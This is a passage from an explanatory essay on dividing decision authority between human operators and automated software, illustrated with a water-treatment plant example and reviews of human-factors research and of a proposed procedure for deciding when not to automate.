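| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force precisely |
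| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a lot for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who took the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. At the water plant, software would measure how long the reading stayed high, and the operator would judge whether the storm had fouled the sensor.

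Fitts's group did not intend such a literal reading. They wrote about "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build. Some entries are now out of date, since computers store far more than anyone can remember, and learned models generalise from examples, which is a kind of inductive reasoning. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough description of how designers divide work, with routine tasks going to machines and unusual ones to people, but the fact that designers usually do this is not evidence that they should.

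Critics also found the comparison paradoxical, because once somebody can describe a person's task exactly, an engineer can build a machine to do it. By that reasoning, the list would eventually leave people with nothing to do. Fitts accepted much of this in 1962, when he called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou reply that the list assigns people the abilities that nobody can describe mechanically. Learned models weaken this reply because they can pick up a skill from examples without anyone describing it.

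### Dividing a task changes it

Dekker and Woods (2002) raise a different objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. MABA-MABA is a nickname for lists like Fitts's ("men are better at, machines are better at"), which treat a machine as a substitute that does one part of the job and leaves the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that automation instead transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines.

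Automation can change the conditions in which people work. Cummings reports that driverless trucks in mines repeated their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road, which made it hard for people to drive there, and engineers had to program some variation into the routes. At the water plant, software that adjusts the chemical doses would save the operator her daily walk along the lines. She might have smelled solvent on that walk, so the plant's designer could no longer count her sense of smell as a safeguard.

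*The ironies of human factors* (2025) complains that engineers who compared people with machines tried from the start to make people perform as reliably as machines, through training, better design and automation. That aim is sensible in ordinary cases, but in exceptional cases operators are useful because they can depart from the routine.

Instead of asking which tasks people and machines should each do, Dekker and Woods would ask "How do we make them get along together?" De Winter and Dodou answer that theories of cooperation do not tell a designer whether to automate a given task, and are hard to disprove. They also point out that the 1951 report anticipated much of the criticism. It warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their manual skill, and that controllers could not make good decisions in an emergency unless they had been following the traffic just before it.

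The reply is right that somebody still has to decide who closes the valve, but the objection matters for how to decide. A designer should judge the operator by the skills she will have after several years with the new software, because her skills at installation may not last.

### Do levels of automation predict performance?

The ten-level scale and the shorter ladder of authority help describe who may do what. Some researchers also hope to use such levels to predict how well people and software will perform. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments, and the results suggested that more automation improves performance in routine operation but worsens it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

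Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that this carries over to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four and their own simulator study with licensed nuclear operators, most of the correlations between the degree of automation and people's performance, workload or awareness were zero. These zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the ranking method counts a difference only if it is statistically significant, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

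People who run automated systems have had trouble with levels of automation too. According to a US government working group that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines wrote policies that defined such levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations do not fall into a single order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

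Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues agree in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that there are too few studies of real operators. Their main objection to the simulator study, Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), is that a valve in the plant failed while the software that helped operators run test procedures kept working. Working software may well make a broken valve easier to handle. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and it tested operators' awareness of which readings were important, not of their current values. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for real workplaces.

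A water company therefore cannot predict the result of choosing a level of automation from a scale. To find out, it would have to let its own operators work with the software and then make the software fail in a simulator.

One experiment gives some support for leaving people a real decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified a target and the pilots controlled the weapon release than when the system was fully automated. But response time is only one part of oversight, and an alert pilot can still approve the wrong target.

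### Six questions about each decision

Authority is easier to assign one decision at a time than for a whole job or plant. Stopping a production line and restarting it, for example, are separate decisions that may need to be assigned differently. For each decision, a designer can work through six questions.

The designer adds up the time the operator needs to notice the problem, find out what is happening, decide and act. If the total is longer than the time before harm occurs, the software has to act first. This comparison determines only who acts first, because somebody may still be able to reverse the action later.

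**Who has the better information?** The answer depends on what the operator can know at that moment. If she sees only the reading the rule uses, the company can give her another source, such as a camera, or let someone standing beside the line decide.

The break-even calculation gives the number of mistaken takeovers at which the operator's power to override the rule does as much harm as good. If she cannot recognise exceptions well enough to stay below that number, she needs a narrower power. For example, she could override the rule only when she can name a fact that it does not use.

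**What does each kind of error cost?** Let *N* be the cost of acting when there was no need, and *M* the cost of failing to act when there was. If the probability that action is needed is *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *N* on average and not acting costs *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when:

*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

The division of authority should depend partly on whether the plant can undo the action. If the action can be undone but the harm from waiting cannot, the software can act at once and let the operator reverse it. If the action cannot be undone and there is time, a person should approve it first. If neither can be undone, the designer should look for a reversible temporary step, such as holding the water.

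**Has the person had recent practice?** This depends on how many similar cases she has decided recently, at work or in a simulator, and whether she learned how they turned out. If she has decided almost none, she needs exercises, a specialist to call, or a fallback state that does not depend on her judgement.

The answers to these six questions can conflict. The hardest case is an action that has to happen within seconds and cannot be undone. In the sudden dive of the Qantas A330, for example, better data mattered more than a stronger right to override. The questions come from accidents and from studies of single problems, and nobody has tested whether designers who use all six make better choices.

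### Three decisions at the water plant

The figures in this example are invented. The overflow trip switches off a pump when the water in a storage tank reaches a switch near the top. The pump delivers 50 litres a second and the tank has room for another 1,000 litres, so without the trip, water would reach the electrical room 20 seconds later. Rejecting a day's production means draining a full reservoir because a laboratory test suggests that the water is contaminated.

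| | Overflow trip | Turbidity stop | Rejecting a day's production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | 20 seconds | 40 minutes | One day |
| Time the operator needs | 1 minute | 10 minutes | Several hours |
| What she can learn in time | Nothing | Whether the water is clear | A second test result, news from upstream |
| Cost of acting needlessly | $200 | $500 | $60,000 |
| Cost of failing to act | $100,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
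| Acting is better above a probability of | 0.2% | 1% | 6% |
| Can the plant undo it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her recent practice | Restarts pumps every week | Several cases a month | One case in several years |
| Who acts first | Software | Software | Software holds the water |
| Who has the last word | Operator, after a check | Operator, after a check | Head of water quality |

The overflow trip has to act before a person can step in. It should also act on very weak evidence, because a needless trip costs one five-hundredth as much as a flood. If foam on the water sets off the switch, the operator can find that out afterwards by looking at the tank, and then restart the pump. She should also be able to stop the pump herself at any time, because the switch may be stuck. Since a mistaken stop costs so little, it makes sense to let her stop the pump freely but require a check before she restarts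 it.

With the turbidity rule, she would have time to decide before the software acts. Water spends 40 minutes in a holding tank before it leaves the plant, and she can reach the line, look at the water and decide within ten minutes. The software should still stop the line without waiting for her, because a stop does little harm and she may be busy elsewhere. If she then finds that the water is clear, she marks the reading as invalid and restarts the line.

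This answer changes when the reservoir is low. Suppose three of the four lines have already stopped and the town has two hours of water left. A needless stop of the last line would cost $40,000 because the hospital would run short, so stopping is better only if the water is more than 44% likely to be dirty. A high reading after a storm may not make dirty water that likely, and the operator's look at the water is worth much more than before. The software should give her a 20-minute countdown before it stops the line. That is long enough for her to walk over and look, and the holding tank meanwhile keeps the doubtful water inside the plant. If she does not respond, the software closes the line and the tank's outlet.

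Rejecting a day's production differs because the plant cannot recover water it has drained or recall water the town has drunk. But it can hold the water in the reservoir for a day and supply the town from another one. If the first test indicates a 10% chance of contamination, which is above the 6% threshold, someone who had to choose immediately should drain the reservoir, wasting an average of $54,000 worth of good water. A second test costs $300 and takes four hours. If it is reliable, it would prevent nearly all of that waste.

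The software can therefore hold the water by itself but should not drain or release it. The operator rarely has to choose between draining and releasing the water, so her experience is a poor reason to give her the decision. The company should give it to its head of water quality, who has no production target to meet and has time to call the laboratory and ask whether somebody mixed up the sample bottles.

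In all three cases, a fairly small probability of harm justifies acting. The cases differ mainly in how much a person can find out in the time available and whether the plant can reverse the action.

### What has to surround the decision

A well-designed division of authority does not help if the operator lacks a working control or the fallback fails. The table lists seven supporting principles and the kind of evidence behind each.

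| Principle | At the water plant | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that do not depend on the rule's own inputs | A laboratory sample or a phone call can escalate a case | Accident investigation (737 MAX) |
| Means and time that match the authority | A way to invalidate a reading; a countdown longer than the walk | Accident investigation (Vandellòs, Forsmark) |
| No penalty for a reasoned override | The company judges her on what she knew at the time | Argument, with indirect evidence |
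| Recorded reasons, and review of both overrides and non-overrides | Laboratory samples after both | Argument, with indirect evidence |
| A limit on escalations | A maximum number of calls per hour | Experiments on advice; the Waymo outage |
| Regular practice without the software | Manual control for part of a shift; simulated faults | Experiments, mostly with learners |
| A tested fallback state | A yearly trial of supply from stored water | Accident investigation (Forsmark) |

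The principles can conflict. Each independent trigger adds false alarms that use up the operator's limited time, so the plant has to keep the triggers that add the most information. It also needs to decide beforehand what the software does with a case above the limit. For the turbidity rule, the software could close the line.

The evidence about penalties is indirect. Neither the Kentucky bail judges' response to a recommendation nor the call to protect grid staff after the 2003 North American blackout shows that operators decide better when their employer promises not to punish them for overrides. Operators should have to give a reason for an override, because a promise that covered every override would also protect careless ones.

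Companies tend to review overrides and ignore the cases in which the operator left the software alone. Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians agree with their AI to detect overreliance. The rate is hard to interpret by itself, because agreement in 98% of cases could mean that the software is excellent or that the clinicians have stopped checking it. Comparing the software's output with an independent answer, such as a laboratory result, can distinguish these explanations.

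Finding missed exceptions takes careful sampling. Suppose the operator overrides the rule in 80 of the 100 exceptional cases and in none of the 19,900 ordinary ones, and the plant can review 400 of the cases she left alone. A random sample would contain 0.4 missed exceptions on average. If the plant instead sampled from the cases flagged by the earlier detector, which flags 80% of exceptional cases and 5% of ordinary ones, it would find about six.

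Ong and colleagues propose that clinicians practice on simulated cases in which the AI fails, then discuss why they trusted or rejected it. They also suggest unannounced breaks from the AI in everyday work. They argue for both by analogy with aviation and have not tested either in hospitals. An unannounced break would reveal more about clinicians' readiness than a planned exercise, but the patients treated that day would lose whatever benefit the AI gives.

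A fallback needs trials for a similar reason, as the failed generators at Forsmark showed. Stopping in the street may be safe for one Waymo car, but it caused trouble when many did it together. A trial at the water plant should therefore start with all four lines closed, not just one.

### Has anyone tested a complete method?

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from a laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, proposes a formal procedure for deciding what to leave to people. It argues that companies usually compare costs and overlook slower losses, such as no longer having staff who could take over if the software failed.

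Under their procedure, a job has to pass five gates in order. Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. Analysts then score the job from 0 to 1 on the loss of tacit knowledge, the loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and the loss of public trust. The score for tacit knowledge, for example, is:

0.4 × (1 − how far people can write the knowledge down) + 0.3 × how hard it is to rebuild + 0.3 × how much depends on it

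A job fails a gate if it scores 0.70 or higher. If the job fails on benefit, knowledge or resilience, people keep it. If it fails on regulation, the AI does the work and a person supervises. If it fails on trust, the AI assists and a person decides. A job that passes every gate still gets a human supervisor if the weighted average of its four scores is 0.60 or higher.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues applied this to four invented roles. Invoice entry passed every test, so the company would automate it. People would keep incident sorting, which scored 0.82 on loss of resilience, and senior reviews of system design, which scored 0.80 on tacit knowledge. Managers who coach staff would get an AI assistant.

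These examples show how the procedure works but don't establish whether it gives good answers. The weights and thresholds come from a consensus within the laboratory. The team is comparing the procedure with past automation decisions but has no results yet, and nobody has measured whether two analysts would score the same job alike. The team reports that three of the four outcomes would stay the same if the thresholds rose by up to 14%. Those outcomes are therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that they are correct.

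The scoring also handles rare exceptions poorly. The tacit-knowledge score rises with the frequency of exceptions, so a job in which 0.5% of cases are exceptional scores less than 0.001 higher than one with none. Other questions, such as the impact of an error and whether a manual backup exists, may still protect such a job. A safety device can also fail to pass the first gate. The overflow trip saves almost no labour, so it passes only if somebody puts a price on the floods it prevents, which the procedure allows but does not require.

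The procedure does address a weakness of deciding case by case. A company could make ten sensible choices to automate and leave its operators with too little practice for the eleventh decision. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues therefore calculate the share of a process's working time that software has taken over, and issue a warning at 80%. They cancel the warning if a regulation requires a person somewhere in the process, but this exception is doubtful because that person may only rubber-stamp the software's decisions, as Poland's employment advisers often did.

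Zhao and colleagues offer a scale for grading claims of this kind. It runs from an untested concept, through tests on prepared data, replays of past incidents, and user studies or deployment, to a controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation. A grade applies only to the component evaluated, so a good test of a sensor is not evidence for the rule that uses it. *When Not to Automate* still has the lowest grade. Replaying past decisions, which the Santander team has begun, would move it up two steps, although people who already know how a decision turned out may score the job differently.
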